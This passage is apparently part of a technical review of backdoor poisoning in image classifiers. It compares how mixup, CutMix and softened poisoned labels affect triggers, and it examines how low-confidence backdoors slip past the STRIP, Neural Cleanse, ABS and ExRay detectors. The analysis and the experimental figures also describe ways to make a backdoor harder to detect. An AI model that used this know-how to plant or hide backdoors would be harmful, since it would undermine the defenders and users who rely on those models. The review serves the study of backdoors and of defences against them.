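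Smoothing hardly affects some other privacy attacks. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack that recovers training text from a language model's fine-tuning gradients. For texts of 16 tokens (words or parts of words), it recovered everything at every smoothing factor from 0.1 to 0.4. For 32 tokens, it recovered 78% at the weakest smoothing and 76% at the strongest. The effect is small because smoothing changes the gradient term that the attack relies on only from 1 to 1 − α/C.

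### What mixup and CutMix do to a trigger

Mixup and CutMix also give every training example a soft label, but they alter the images as well. Developers use both to improve accuracy, and here too the defender does the softening. Mixup is the blending of two images and their labels in one ratio, mentioned earlier, with a weight λ drawn at random between 0 and 1:

mixed image = λ · x₁ + (1 − λ) · x₂

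mixed label = λ · y₁ + (1 − λ) · y₂

CutMix cuts a rectangle from one image, pastes it over another, and weights the two labels by the area each image covers. If the rectangle covers 30% of the picture, its class gets a weight of 0.3.

Suppose mixup combines the picture of a horse that has the trigger pattern in its corner and the false label "bird" with a clean picture of a ship, at λ = 0.7. The result shows a faded horse and a fainter ship, with the pattern at 70% of its contrast, and the label is 0.7 "bird" and 0.3 "ship". Mixup treats the pattern like any other part of the picture, so the pattern and the weight on "bird" shrink by the same proportion. Across many such pairs, a stronger pattern always comes with more "bird", so the network can still learn to connect "bird" with the pattern, which appears at full strength at test time.

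With CutMix, the label's weight on "bird" is no longer proportional to the pattern's visibility. If the pasted piece of ship covers 30% of the horse and hides the pattern, the label is still 0.7 "bird", although the picture contains neither a bird nor the pattern. If the piece misses the pattern, the pattern stays at full contrast with the same label. If a small piece of the stamped horse is pasted onto the ship and includes the pattern, the full pattern appears with perhaps only 0.1 "bird".

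How much CutMix weakens the backdoor depends on whether the attacker changed the labels. In a clean-label attack on the bird class, the trigger pattern appears only on real birds. The CutMix label depends on how much of the picture comes from a bird image, and a network that can recognise pieces of birds can predict this without the pattern. The pattern adds no information, so training should do little to strengthen the network's response to it.

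When the attacker has changed the labels, the pattern remains the only clue. Let s be the share of the composite that comes from a stamped horse, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, and assume that the pattern is small and sits at a random place. It is then visible with probability s, and the label gives "bird" a weight of s. The average weight on "bird" among composites with a visible pattern is

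E[s²] / E[s] = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

and among composites where the pattern is hidden it is 1/3. The pattern still doubles the weight on "bird" and brings it above one half. By this estimate, CutMix alone should not be enough to remove a backdoor that rests on changed labels, although it would lower the model's confidence. The estimate ignores how a network treats an unmixed image at test time, so it needs an experiment.

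### Mixup and CutMix against patches

The best-known measurements come from clean-label attacks, where the analysis favours CutMix. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, put a 4 × 4 patch on CIFAR-10 images of one target class and left the labels correct. They trained a ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the one in the ImageNette test, and checked how often it classified patched images from one other class as the target class. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, repeated the experiment with 20 training runs per setting instead of four. The extra runs make the second measurement more precise, but it isn't independent because the paper extends the first and shares most of its authors.

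| Target-class images with a patch | Paper | No mixing | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Borgnia and colleagues, 2020 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| All | Borgnia and colleagues, 2021 | 98.3% | 99.8% | 14.1% |
| 10% | Borgnia and colleagues, 2020 | 57% | 42% | 23% |
| 10% | Borgnia and colleagues, 2021 | 45.6% | 23.9% | 7.0% |

The 2020 paper's conclusion that mixup does not defend against the patch holds only when every image of the target class carries the patch. When a tenth of the class carried it, which is 1% of the training set, mixup cut the attack's success rate by about a quarter in the first paper and about half in the second.

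Clean accuracy helps explain the difference. Without mixing, accuracy was 85% when every target-class image was patched and 94% when only a tenth were. The nine-point gap is nearly what the network would lose by misclassifying every image in one of the ten classes. It had learned the patch instead of the target class, so it failed on unpatched images of that class. Mixup left accuracy at 85% because the patch still appeared wherever the class did. CutMix restored it to 94% because many composites showed part of a target-class image without the patch, so the network had to learn what the class looks like.

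*DP-InstaHide* also covers two more elaborate attacks that keep the labels correct, again with 20 runs each. The clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues distorts the images before stamping the trigger on them. Mixup reduced its success rate from 65% to 25%, and CutMix reduced it to 15%. A hidden-trigger attack makes small changes to the training images to prepare the network for a patch that appears only at test time. Its success rate was 60% without mixing, 20% with mixup and 10% with CutMix.

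Based on such results, *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), a software toolkit for backdoor research, includes CutMix among the defences that suppress poison during training. The evidence above supports including it for patch triggers on correctly labelled images. It doesn't cover the standard attack with changed labels, where the average label still favours the target class. Nor does it cover triggers that fill the whole image, such as noise or a sinusoidal wave, because nearly every composite made from such an image still contains a recognisable piece of the trigger.

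### Mixup after the backdoor is in place

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) applied mixup to networks after they had already learned a backdoor. The networks were fine-tuned (trained a little further) on a clean set 5% the size of the original training data. Every label in this set was correct, so mixup softened no poisoned labels. The experiment measured how fast an existing backdoor fades, as part of a comparison with the paper's own repair method.

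The table gives the attack success rate before and after. "Ordinary fine-tuning" includes random crops, flips and cutout, which blanks out a square of the image and leaves the label hard. The last column comes from a separate run with a smaller cutout square of 3 × 3 pixels. Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass, was tested on a dataset of traffic signs, and the other attacks were tested on CIFAR-10.

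| Attack and share of poisoned images | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mixup | Small cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 3 × 3 patch, 10% | 100% | 17.2% | 68.2% | 28.2% |
| Trojan, 3 × 3 computed patch, 5% | 100% | 71.8% | 96.2% | 50.2% |
| Blended noise, 10% | 99.97% | 36.6% | 99.1% | 15.3% |
| Clean-label patch with distortion, 8% | 99.2% | 75.1% | 93.8% | 73.3% |
| SIG, brightness wave, 8% | 99.9% | 9.2% | 52.1% | 99.95% |
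| Refool, reflection, 8% | 95.2% | 14.4% | 8.8% | 91.9% |

Mixup left a higher attack success rate than ordinary fine-tuning for five of the six triggers. On average, the backdoor still worked on 70% of triggered images after mixup, compared with 37% after ordinary fine-tuning, and clean accuracy was also lower, at 77.9% against 80.6%. Mixup may slow the network's adjustment to the clean data and so protect whatever it had learned before, including the backdoor. But the runs also differ in how they alter the images, which can matter a lot even when the labels stay hard. In the small cutout column, training with hard labels did well against the Blended noise and failed completely against the brightness wave. Li and colleagues conclude that these augmentations help only when the altered images happen to resemble the trigger, an explanation that attributes the effect to the images rather than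 the labels.

### Separating the label from the image

The mixup and CutMix experiments can't isolate the effect of soft labels, because they always changed the images and labels together. If CutMix reduces attack success from 98% to 14%, the cause may be that pasted rectangles cover the trigger patches, that the patches appear in images of other classes, or that the labels are soft.

Cutout comes closest to separating the effect of the softened label from that of the altered image, since it removes part of an image as CutMix does but keeps the hard label. Borgnia and colleagues tested both against Witches' Brew, an attack that corrupts training images so that the network misclassifies one specific picture without a trigger. The attack succeeded in 90% of 20 runs without a defence, 60% with cutout and 75% with CutMix, so the two defences differed by three runs. When the attacker prepared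 for the defence, the order reversed, to 81% with cutout and 60% with CutMix. These results don't clearly show that softer labels helped. The two methods also differ in more than their labels, because cutout leaves a blank square and CutMix fills it with part of an image from another class.

A cleaner comparison would train on the same composites with hard labels, always giving each composite the class that covers the larger area. If the experimenter instead drew one of the two classes at random in proportion to its area, the average label would equal the soft one, and the network would in effect still be learning from soft labels.

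The opposite case, soft labels on unaltered images, is also easy to construct. With all area shares equally likely, the larger image covers 75% of the composite on average, and the other 25% belongs to an image drawn at random from all the classes. Moving those weights to the unaltered larger image gives, on average, a label smoothed with α = 0.25. Four training runs would then cover every combination:

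| | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | Ordinary training | Label smoothing, α = 0.25 |
| CutMix composites | Class with the larger area | Ordinary CutMix |

If both CutMix rows suppressed the backdoor equally well, the pasted rectangles would be the cause. This is the likelier outcome for a patch on correctly labelled images, because training with hard labels would still teach the network to recognise pieces of the target class without the patch. The outcome is harder to predict for an attack that changes labels, so the comparison should include both kinds of poison. It should use a poisoning rate low enough for the attack success rate to move in either direction, and enough repeated runs to distinguish a real change from the one- to three-point shifts on ImageNette.

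## Experiments that soften only the poisoned labels

Two papers tested attacks that soften the labels of the poisoned examples and leave every other label hard. In *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, the attacker only contributes data and has to imitate soft labels with hard ones. In *LSP Framework*, the attacker trains the model before handing it over, so they can use any label. Both attackers want the model's confidence to be low to avoid detection.

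### Relabelling by chance

Peng and colleagues give each triggered image the target label with probability p and otherwise keep its true label. They later retitled the paper *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors*; the figures below come from the first version. To choose p, the attacker trains a separate clean model and measures its confidence on each image. The value of p is near 0.6 for a clear picture of a horse and lower for pictures that are hard to classify, where a smaller p is enough to make the target class the top prediction.

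Two theorems predict the confidence that results. One covers a single trigger. Let t be the probability that the image belongs to the target class anyway. An image that already has the target label keeps it, and any other image receives it with probability p, so

confidence with one trigger = t + (1 − t) · p

For a clear picture of a horse and the target class "bird", t is close to zero and the confidence is p. The result holds if the network reproduces the proportions of the labels in its training data and the trigger doesn't hide what the picture shows.

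The other theorem covers k triggers on the same image. It assumes that the attacker planted all of them with the same p and chose the images for each trigger independently:

expected confidence with k triggers = t + (1 − t) · [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the k triggers would have changed the label. With p = 0.6 and t = 0, the expected confidence is 0.6 for one trigger, 0.84 for two, 0.936 for three and 0.974 for four. In principle, the attacker can therefore adjust the model's confidence at test time by changing the number of triggers.

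The formula for several triggers describes images that the training set hardly contains. In the experiments, each of four triggers appears on 1% of the training images. If the choices are independent, about 30 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 carry exactly two triggers, and the chance that even one image carries all four is about 1 in 2,000. The network therefore has to extrapolate to images with all four triggers, and the loss doesn't force its outputs there to match the theorem. If each trigger instead adds a fixed amount to the logits, as in the earlier toy model, a second trigger would raise the confidence from 60% to more than 99%.

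Random variation in the labels also matters when there is only one trigger. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the training set is about 50 images per class. If each of them is relabeled "bird" with probability 0.6, the chance is about 10% that at least half of a given class keep their true label, leaving the target class without a majority among them. A traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes has only about nine triggered images per class, and the chance rises to 27%. This would not affect a network that pools the evidence from all classes, but if a network learns a somewhat different rule for each class, the backdoor would fail on classes where too few labels changed.

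### Success with four triggers, confidence with one

Peng and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs) and CelebA, where three facial attributes such as smiling combine into eight classes. Each soft-label model contained four triggers of one type: a BadNets checkerboard in each corner, SIG waves of four frequencies, or four WaNet warps. The hard-label model contained only the most effective of the four, placed on 4% of the training images so that both attackers poisoned the same number of images.

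| Attack success rate, hard → soft labels | BadNets | SIG | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 98.95% → 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.92% → 98.79% | 99.96% → 94.32% | 99.37% → 100% |
| GTSRB | 100% → 100% | 99.36% → 98.56% | 99.57% → 99.64% |
| CelebA | 100% → 99.98% | 99.87% → 96.67% | 99.87% → 99.77% |

Attack success fell in six of the twelve comparisons, and the two largest drops were both for SIG. This might be because four overlaid waves form a pattern that the network almost never saw in training, although four warps also distort one another and still reached 100% success on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points and was higher with soft labels in five of the twelve comparisons.

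The soft-label models were tested with four triggers and the hard-label models with only one, so the table can't show that a trigger stays as effective when the labels are softened. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a single soft-label trigger may not be very effective, and they found that two were usually enough for an acceptable success rate. The hard-label attacker had the advantage of using the best of the four triggers, but success was already near 100%, so that can't have mattered much.

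With one trigger active, the average confidence in the target class was often about 50%, compared with nearly 100% for hard labels, and it generally rose as more triggers were added. The high success rates, however, came from using four triggers together, for which the theorem predicts a confidence of about 97%. An attacker who adds triggers for reliability therefore raises the confidence that the attack was meant to keep low, and also has to put more visible marks on the image.

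An average confidence of 50% in the target class can also arise in two ways. The model might give the target class roughly 50% on every triggered image, as the theorem describes, in which case trigger overfitting would have eased. Or it might give nearly 100% on half of the images and nearly zero on the rest, because it has memorised which training images were relabelled and generalises from them erratically. In that case, the trigger would still dominate completely whenever it worked. A histogram of confidence over the test images would distinguish the two cases.

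Two more runs would clarify the effect of the labels. One would compare a single trigger under soft and hard labels, using the same number of images. The other would plant and activate four hard-label triggers to measure how much of the soft-label attack's success comes from stacking triggers.

### Writing the soft label directly

In *LSP Framework*, Li and colleagues consider a customer who pays a company to train a classifier and receives the finished model. The company is the attacker. It can set a soft label directly in the training procedure, so it doesn't need to imitate one with a mixture of hard labels.

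To build the label, the attacker gives the target class a raw score r, gives every other class a raw score of 1, and applies softmax. With C classes, the target class receives

target weight = eʳ / (eʳ + (C − 1) · e)

With r = 2 and ten classes, the target's weight is 0.232 and every other class gets 0.085. With 200 classes and the same r, the target gets 0.0135 and the others 0.0050 each. The target class has 2.7 times the weight of any other class in both cases, so it should still be the top prediction. Ordinary smoothing would produce the same labels with α = 0.85 for ten classes and α = 0.99 for 200, but here only the poisoned examples receive them.

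The experiments covered six combinations of dataset and trigger, each with its own r, based on an estimate of what was needed to evade detection. FMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes. The random-square trigger is a BadNets patch that varies in position and colour, and the colour trigger shifts the colours of the entire image. The table lists the target weight given by the formula.

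| Dataset (classes) | Trigger | Target weight | Success, hard labels | Success, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (10) | BadNets | 57.5% | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| FMNIST (10) | Label-consistent patch | 62.3% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | Random square | 23.2% | 100% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | WaNet | 29.0% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| GTSRB (43) | Colour shift | 4.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| TinyImageNet (200) | Blended | 1.35% | 100% | 99.4% |

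Success fell by 0.1 to 0.6 points in five settings and rose by 0.6 points for WaNet. This comparison is much fairer than the one with stacked triggers, because the hard and soft versions differ only in the labels of the poisoned examples. It also uses far more training runs. Li and colleagues trained 100 models for each version of each attack, ten for each of ten target classes. But most of the poisoning rates were 10% or more, so the models had plenty of poisoned examples to learn from. The results don't show how well such weak labels would work with only a few poisoned images.

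The soft-label models lost little or no clean accuracy, scoring between 0.2 points below and 1.1 points above models trained on the same dataset without poison. This is consistent with the loss function, since the clean examples keep their hard labels and the network can distinguish triggered images from the rest.

The confidence figures in *LSP Framework* come from the label formula. For r = 2, the paper lists a confidence of 23.20% and a cross-entropy loss of 1.4612, which is −ln 0.232. The loss on poisoned examples would be lowest at these values, but a trained model's average confidence on new triggered images may differ. Peng and colleagues found a confidence of roughly 50%, which is better evidence because it was measured.

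#### Why the backdoor still forms quickly

Li and colleagues also tracked the attack success rate during training. It rose slightly more slowly with soft labels than with hard ones, but levelled off after around ten epochs (passes through the training set) in both cases. Clean accuracy was still improving after 15 epochs, so the attacker doesn't need to train for longer to plant the backdoor with soft labels.

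The delay is small because the soft label pushes down the logit of the image's true class almost as strongly as a hard label does, although it pushes up the target's logit much more weakly. In the earlier example, the network gives a stamped horse 0.91 for "horse" and 0.01 for "bird". A hard label pushes the "bird" logit up with a strength of 0.99, while a soft label with 0.232 on "bird" pushes it up with a strength of only 0.22. The hard label pushes the "horse" logit down with a strength of 0.91, and the soft label does so with a strength of 0.91 − 0.085, or about 0.83. The network classifies the horse as a bird once the "horse" logit falls below the "bird" logit, and the soft label closes most of that gap by lowering "horse".

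The other kind of soft label, which leaves the remaining weight on the true class, lacks this advantage. An average label of 0.6 "bird" and 0.4 "horse" pushes "horse" down with a strength of only 0.51, and the push stops once the probability of "horse" reaches 0.4. This helps explain why Peng and colleagues needed more than one trigger, while *LSP Framework* reports high success with a single trigger and a much smaller weight on the target class.

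#### Less certain, but still indifferent to the picture

The labels in *LSP Framework* address only half of trigger overfitting, because they reduce the model's confidence without training it to use the rest of the image. A horse image and a ship image stamped with the trigger have exactly the same label, so the network can fit both by learning one fixed output for the trigger.

Results with the label-consistent patch suggest that the network responds to the patch with a fixed output instead of weighing it together with the object. The poisoned images in this attack really belong to the target class, but their softened labels give that class less weight than unstamped images' labels give to their own classes. A network that weighed the patch together with the object should, if anything, treat the patch as slight evidence against the target class. Yet 99.1% of the triggered test images were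 assigned to that class. The distortion that normally accompanies this attack probably also encourages the fixed response.

Relabelling by chance keeps part of the weight on the true class, which differs from image to image. To fit these labels, the network must still recognise the horse or the ship when the trigger is present. This design should therefore do more than the other to prevent trigger overfitting in the full sense.

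Abbasi, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *A Generic Enhancer for Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, combined two ways of making triggered inputs less conspicuous. Label smoothing lowers the model's confidence on poisoned inputs, and a technique they call activation suppression makes the network's neurons behave more alike on clean and poisoned inputs. They report that the combination improved several attacks on three datasets and three network architectures. The effect of label smoothing can't be determined from the combination's success rate alone.

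### Triggered images that keep their true labels

An attacker can also plant a separate group of triggered images with correct labels, which is in effect relabelling by chance with a fixed ratio. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* to make the network's internal representations of poisoned examples more like those of clean ones. Their reasoning is close to that of Peng and colleagues. If some horse images with the trigger are still labelled "horse", the network can't fit the training set by learning that the trigger always means "bird", and has to combine the trigger with features of the object.

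They expected these extra images to reduce attack success, so they compensated by training with a weakened trigger and testing with the full one. In their version of the Blended attack, each triggered training image carries a random half of the pattern's pieces, at three quarters of the usual opacity. They tested both changes on CIFAR-10. Each model was trained with 150 triggered images labelled with the target class, and half of the models were also trained with another 150 triggered images that kept their true labels.

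| Trigger in training | All triggered images relabelled | Half keep their true label |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 89.0% | 52.1% |
| Weakened and varied | 89.0% | 76.5% |

The 52.1% success rate is close to what the loss function predicts, because with equal numbers of the two kinds, the average label of a triggered horse is half "bird" and half "horse". These averages over three runs are also the clearest sign that softening the poisoned labels can seriously weaken a backdoor. The experiment used far fewer poisoned images than the other two papers, and the hard-label attack didn't already succeed every time, so there was more room for the labels to make a difference.

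Qi and colleagues then kept the 150 relabelled images and varied the number of images with true labels. They still used the weakened trigger in training and the full trigger at test time.

| Triggered images with true labels | Share relabelled | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 89.0% |
| 50 | 75% | 86.5% |
| 100 | 60% | 83.9% |
| 150 | 50% | 76.5% |
| 200 | 43% | 74.1% |
| 300 | 33% | 65.6% |
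| 450 | 25% | 56.5% |

Attack success declined steadily as the share of true labels rose, with no sudden drop at one half. A sudden drop would occur only if every triggered image had the same average label and the trigger were the same in training and testing. Here the trigger is stronger at test time, and the network can give different answers for different images, so the decline is gradual.

A patch version of the attack kept two true labels for every false one and succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary BadNets attack. It used four faint patches in training, one per image, and two of them at full opacity at test time. As with the stack of four triggers, the attacker compensated for soft labels with a stronger trigger. Clean accuracy was 91.5% to 91.6% in both versions, compared with 92.0% without poisoning.

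#### Near misses in WaNet

Nguyen and Tran's WaNet has an extra training mode, called noise mode, that also adds correctly labelled images resembling triggered ones. The attacker applies the chosen warp to 10% of the images and gives them the target label. Another 20% get the same warp with random distortions added and keep their true labels.

There are twice as many true labels as false ones, as in the patch attack by Qi and colleagues, but attack success stayed between 98.8% and 99.9% on all four datasets. The network also classified most of the near misses correctly. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 93.6% on near misses and 94.2% on clean images. Attack success and clean accuracy were about the same without the extra mode.

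The near misses don't weaken the attack, because the network can distinguish them from the real trigger. All images with the exact warp have the target label, so their average label is still hard. The true labels on distorted warps teach the network which warps don't count as the trigger, and its response to the exact trigger stays as strong as before. True labels thus soften a backdoor when they are on images with the trigger itself, but not when they are on images with a pattern the network can distinguish from it. A defender who finds stamped images with correct labels in a dataset can't tell from the labels alone whether the attacker intended the stamps as the real trigger or as near misses.

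### When the trigger is weaker or stronger than in training

The toy model earlier predicted that softening only the poisoned labels makes a backdoor more fragile when something weakens the trigger at test time. By the same arithmetic, a backdoor in a ten-class model would need about 87% of the trigger's strength to work if the poisoned labels put a weight of 0.232 on the target, compared with 50% under hard labels. This assumes that clean horse images get 99% confidence and that the trigger's effect on the logits is proportional to its strength. Several of these experiments are relevant to the prediction, but none tests it directly.

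Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The attack still worked on 96% of the photographs, and in the example they print, the model gave the target class 99.9% confidence. This fits a hard-label backdoor with a wide margin, which WaNet plants even with the noise mode. A similar test of a model trained on soft poisoned labels would be informative, because its margin should be much narrower.

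Using one trigger in an attack designed for four is also a crude way to weaken it. Peng and colleagues found that success generally dropped as they used fewer triggers, which agrees with the prediction. But they varied the number of triggers only within the soft-label attack, and a hard-label model trained on four triggers might also lose some success with fewer.

Qi and colleagues did the opposite, training with a weak trigger and testing with the full one, and their results show a limit of the toy model. The training trigger used half of the pattern at three quarters of the opacity, which is roughly 38% of the full strength. If a trigger's effect grew in proportion to its strength, the full trigger would have about 2.7 times the effect of the training version, enough to send nearly every image to the target class even with only a quarter of the triggered images relabelled. The measured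 success rate was 56.5%. The extra strength helped, but far less than proportionally, so the 87% and similar figures are rough guides to the direction of the effect. To measure its size, researchers would need to compare two models that differ only in their poisoned labels, fading the trigger step by step until each backdoor stops working.

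## Tests of backdoor detectors on low-confidence backdoors

An attacker who softens only the poisoned labels probably gets a backdoor that is more fragile but harder to detect. Many detectors rely on the model overfitting to the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can check whether anything makes the model certain of one class regardless of the rest of the input. The defender can run this check on each input while the model is in use, or on the model itself beforehand.

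### Detectors that rely on trigger overfitting

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check inputs. The defender blends each incoming image with about 100 clean images, one at a time, and records the model's probabilities for every blend. An ordinary horse blended with ships, trucks and cats produces varied and uncertain predictions, while a horse with the trigger keeps producing "bird". STRIP measures the uncertainty as the average entropy over the N blends:

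H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₖ pₙₖ log₂ pₙₖ

The entropy is 0 bits if the model always gives one class a probability of 1, and about 3.3 bits if it always spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. The defender computes the entropy for clean images, sets a threshold that rejects a small share of them, such as 1%, and treats any input below the threshold as triggered. The false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that pass. It was zero in Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with hard labels. For one trigger, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029 bits, and the highest among 2,000 triggered images was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit.

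Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, check the model. For each class, an optimiser searches for a patch that sends every clean image to that class. The patch has a pattern and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The search minimises

cross-entropy for the candidate class + λ · |m|

where |m| is the sum of the mask's values, a measure of the patch's size, and λ is the weight on size. For an ordinary class this usually takes a large patch. For the target class of a backdoor, a few pixels in the place of the trigger are enough.

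An outlier test then compares the patch sizes for all the classes. Each class gets an anomaly index, which is the distance between its patch size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all these distances. A class counts as backdoored if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were below 2.

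*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is one of two later detectors that extend this approach. It changes the activation of one internal neuron at a time and looks for neurons that strongly raise the score of a single class whatever the input. It then reconstructs a trigger to confirm the backdoor. ABS can find larger triggers than Neural Cleanse. In the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, Neural Cleanse detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image and none that covered more than 6%. However, ABS assumes that a single neuron is enough to activate the backdoor.

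*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and Ma, 2021) addresses false alarms that arise because some natural features act like triggers. In one run, for example, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a trigger for "deer" that resembled an antler. ExRay compares a reconstructed trigger with the features that normally separate the source and target classes, and reports a backdoor only if the trigger differs from those features.

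### Stable predictions around triggered inputs

A trigger also makes the predicted class unusually stable. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, added random noise to an image at least 250 times, recorded the predicted class each time and used the entropy of the class counts as a score. A score of zero means the noise never changed the prediction. Scores were much lower for images with a working trigger than for clean images or images with a pattern the network had never learned. More successful backdoors also had lower scores, with a correlation of −0.77 between score and success rate across 17 CIFAR-10 networks.

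Grosse and colleagues call this stability "backdoor smoothing". The term refers to how smooth the classifier's decisions are around a triggered image, not to label smoothing. All their poisoned examples had hard labels.

A defender who finds a pattern that stabilises a network's predictions can't be sure that anyone planted it. When Grosse and colleagues added patches produced by Neural Cleanse to clean images, their statistical test flagged every patch as a trigger, including those made for networks without a backdoor.

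The noise score uses only the predicted class, so low confidence alone doesn't change it. If the classifier gives "bird" 0.6 and "horse" 0.4 in every noisy copy of an image, the score is zero, as it would be at 100% confidence. But with such a narrow margin, the noise may change the prediction to "horse" in some copies, which would raise the score towards that of a clean image. Grosse and colleagues leave attacks designed to avoid their measure to future work.

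### STRIP against softened labels

STRIP measures the entropy of the predicted probabilities, so softened labels affect it directly. Suppose a triggered image gets 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "horse" in every blend. Its entropy is 0.97 bits, which was also the average for clean images in one of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models. This is above that model's detection threshold of 0.28 bits, so the image would pass even though the model predicts "bird" in every blend.

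Peng and colleagues tested STRIP on their models with randomly relabelled triggers, using a threshold that rejected 1% of clean inputs. The table gives false acceptance rates, so a high value means STRIP missed the attack.

| False acceptance rate, hard → soft labels | BadNets | SIG | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% → 99.6% | 0% → 100% | 1.8% → 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% → 100% | 100% → 98.7% | 97.0% → 99.7% |
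| GTSRB | 0.2% → 98.9% | 82.5% → 100% | 68.0% → 100% |
| CelebA | 0% → 98.8% | 19.5% → 99.95% | 27.8% → 100% |

A detector that flagged 1% of all inputs at random would have a false acceptance rate of 99%, so STRIP did no better than chance on almost every softened backdoor. The clearest evidence is that softening raised the rate to at least 98.8% in all seven comparisons where STRIP caught most of the hard-label attacks.

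The CIFAR-10 results provide little evidence about soft labels, because STRIP had already missed at least 97% of the hard-label attacks. Peng and colleagues found that triggered images still had lower entropy on average, but quite a few clean images also had very low entropy. Rejecting only 1% of clean images therefore required a threshold so low that nearly all triggered images passed too.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, reported zero for the same dataset. Their network was smaller and less accurate, at about 87% against 94%. They also derived the threshold from a normal curve fitted to the clean entropies, whereas Peng and colleagues set it directly on the clean test images. Neither paper shows which difference matters. *MISA* (2021), a paper on another run-time defence, also found backdoored models for which no threshold could separate clean and triggered images. On traffic signs, a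 trigger over the main part of the image could even produce higher entropy than clean images. STRIP can thus fail even when labels are not softened, so a defender should first check that it catches a hard-label backdoor in the same kind of model.

Peng and colleagues don't say how many of their four triggers were active in the STRIP test. Their high attack success rates came from using all four, for which their theorem predicts a confidence of about 97%. At that confidence the entropy would be only about 0.17 bits, below the threshold of 0.28, so STRIP would catch the attack. If fewer triggers were active, the success rates and the false acceptance rates were measured on different attacks. If all four were active, the network must have been much less confident on the blended images than the theorem predicts for unblended ones.

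An attacker can also lower the confidence too far. The softest labels in *LSP Framework* give the target class a probability of 0.232 on CIFAR-10 and spread the rest evenly. Their entropy is 3.2 bits, far above the clean average of roughly 1 bit in Gao and colleagues' models. STRIP as published rejects only inputs with low entropy, but a defender could also reject those with unusually high entropy.

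Gao and colleagues tried an attack designed to hide the difference in entropy between clean and triggered inputs. They added to the training data blended images that contained the trigger and had random labels, which on average amounts to a very soft label. The two kinds of input then had similar entropy, and the attack still succeeded on 99.95% of triggered images. But the entropy of clean images rose above 3 bits and was no longer normally distributed, so a defender could recognise the model as suspicious without seeing any triggered input.

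### Neural Cleanse against softened labels

Peng and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on the same models. The table gives the anomaly index. A star means the target class did not have the smallest patch, so the index doesn't identify the real backdoor.

| Anomaly index, hard → soft labels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.20 → 1.73★ | 5.75 → 3.93 | 5.94 → 3.83 | 4.77 → 2.16 |
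| SIG | 1.87 → 1.19 | 1.63★ → 1.12★ | 2.67 → 1.97 | 3.83 → 1.07★ |
| WaNet | 1.57 → 1.26★ | 0.84★ → 1.81★ | 2.98 → 1.49★ | 1.15★ → 1.31★ |

Where both values have a star, the comparison is meaningless. For example, the increase from 0.84 to 1.81 for WaNet on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that softening made the backdoor easier to find, because Neural Cleanse singled out the wrong class both times.

With the usual threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse identified the target class in seven of the twelve hard-label models and three of the twelve soft-label models. Soft labels helped the attacker, but much less than they did against STRIP. The three backdoors that Neural Cleanse found in soft-label models all used the BadNets patch, the kind of small trigger it was designed to find.

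The stacked triggers may explain why these three remained detectable. The optimiser can build a patch that covers several of the four corner checkerboards, which would raise the model's confidence. Such a patch would be larger than a single hard-label trigger but still small compared with the patches for other classes. This is consistent with the index falling but staying above 2.

### Three detectors on *LSP Framework*

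Li and colleagues ran a larger test with Neural Cleanse, ABS and ExRay. In this test, the hard and soft versions of each attack differ only in the poisoned labels. The table gives the share of models that each detector correctly classified as clean or backdoored. The test used 100 backdoored models for each version of an attack and 400 clean models across the four datasets, so guessing would score about 0.5. Li and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse on the last three triggers because those triggers are not patches.

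| Detection accuracy, hard → soft labels | Neural Cleanse | ABS | ExRay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, BadNets | 0.695 → 0.510 | 0.910 → 0.660 | 0.640 → 0.565 |
| FMNIST, label-consistent patch | 0.505 → 0.490 | 0.570 → 0.590 | 0.560 → 0.510 |
| CIFAR-10, random square | 0.735 → 0.510 | 0.650 → 0.605 | 0.805 → 0.655 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | – | 0.500 → 0.500 | 0.510 → 0.500 |
| GTSRB, colour shift | – | 0.620 → 0.560 | 0.970 → 0.565 |
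| TinyImageNet, Blended | – | 0.880 → 0.555 | 0.740 → 0.535 |

For BadNets on Fashion-MNIST, softening reduced Neural Cleanse's accuracy from 0.695 to 0.510, which is close to guessing, and ABS's from 0.910 to 0.660. The largest drop was in ExRay's accuracy on the colour shift, from 0.970 to 0.565.

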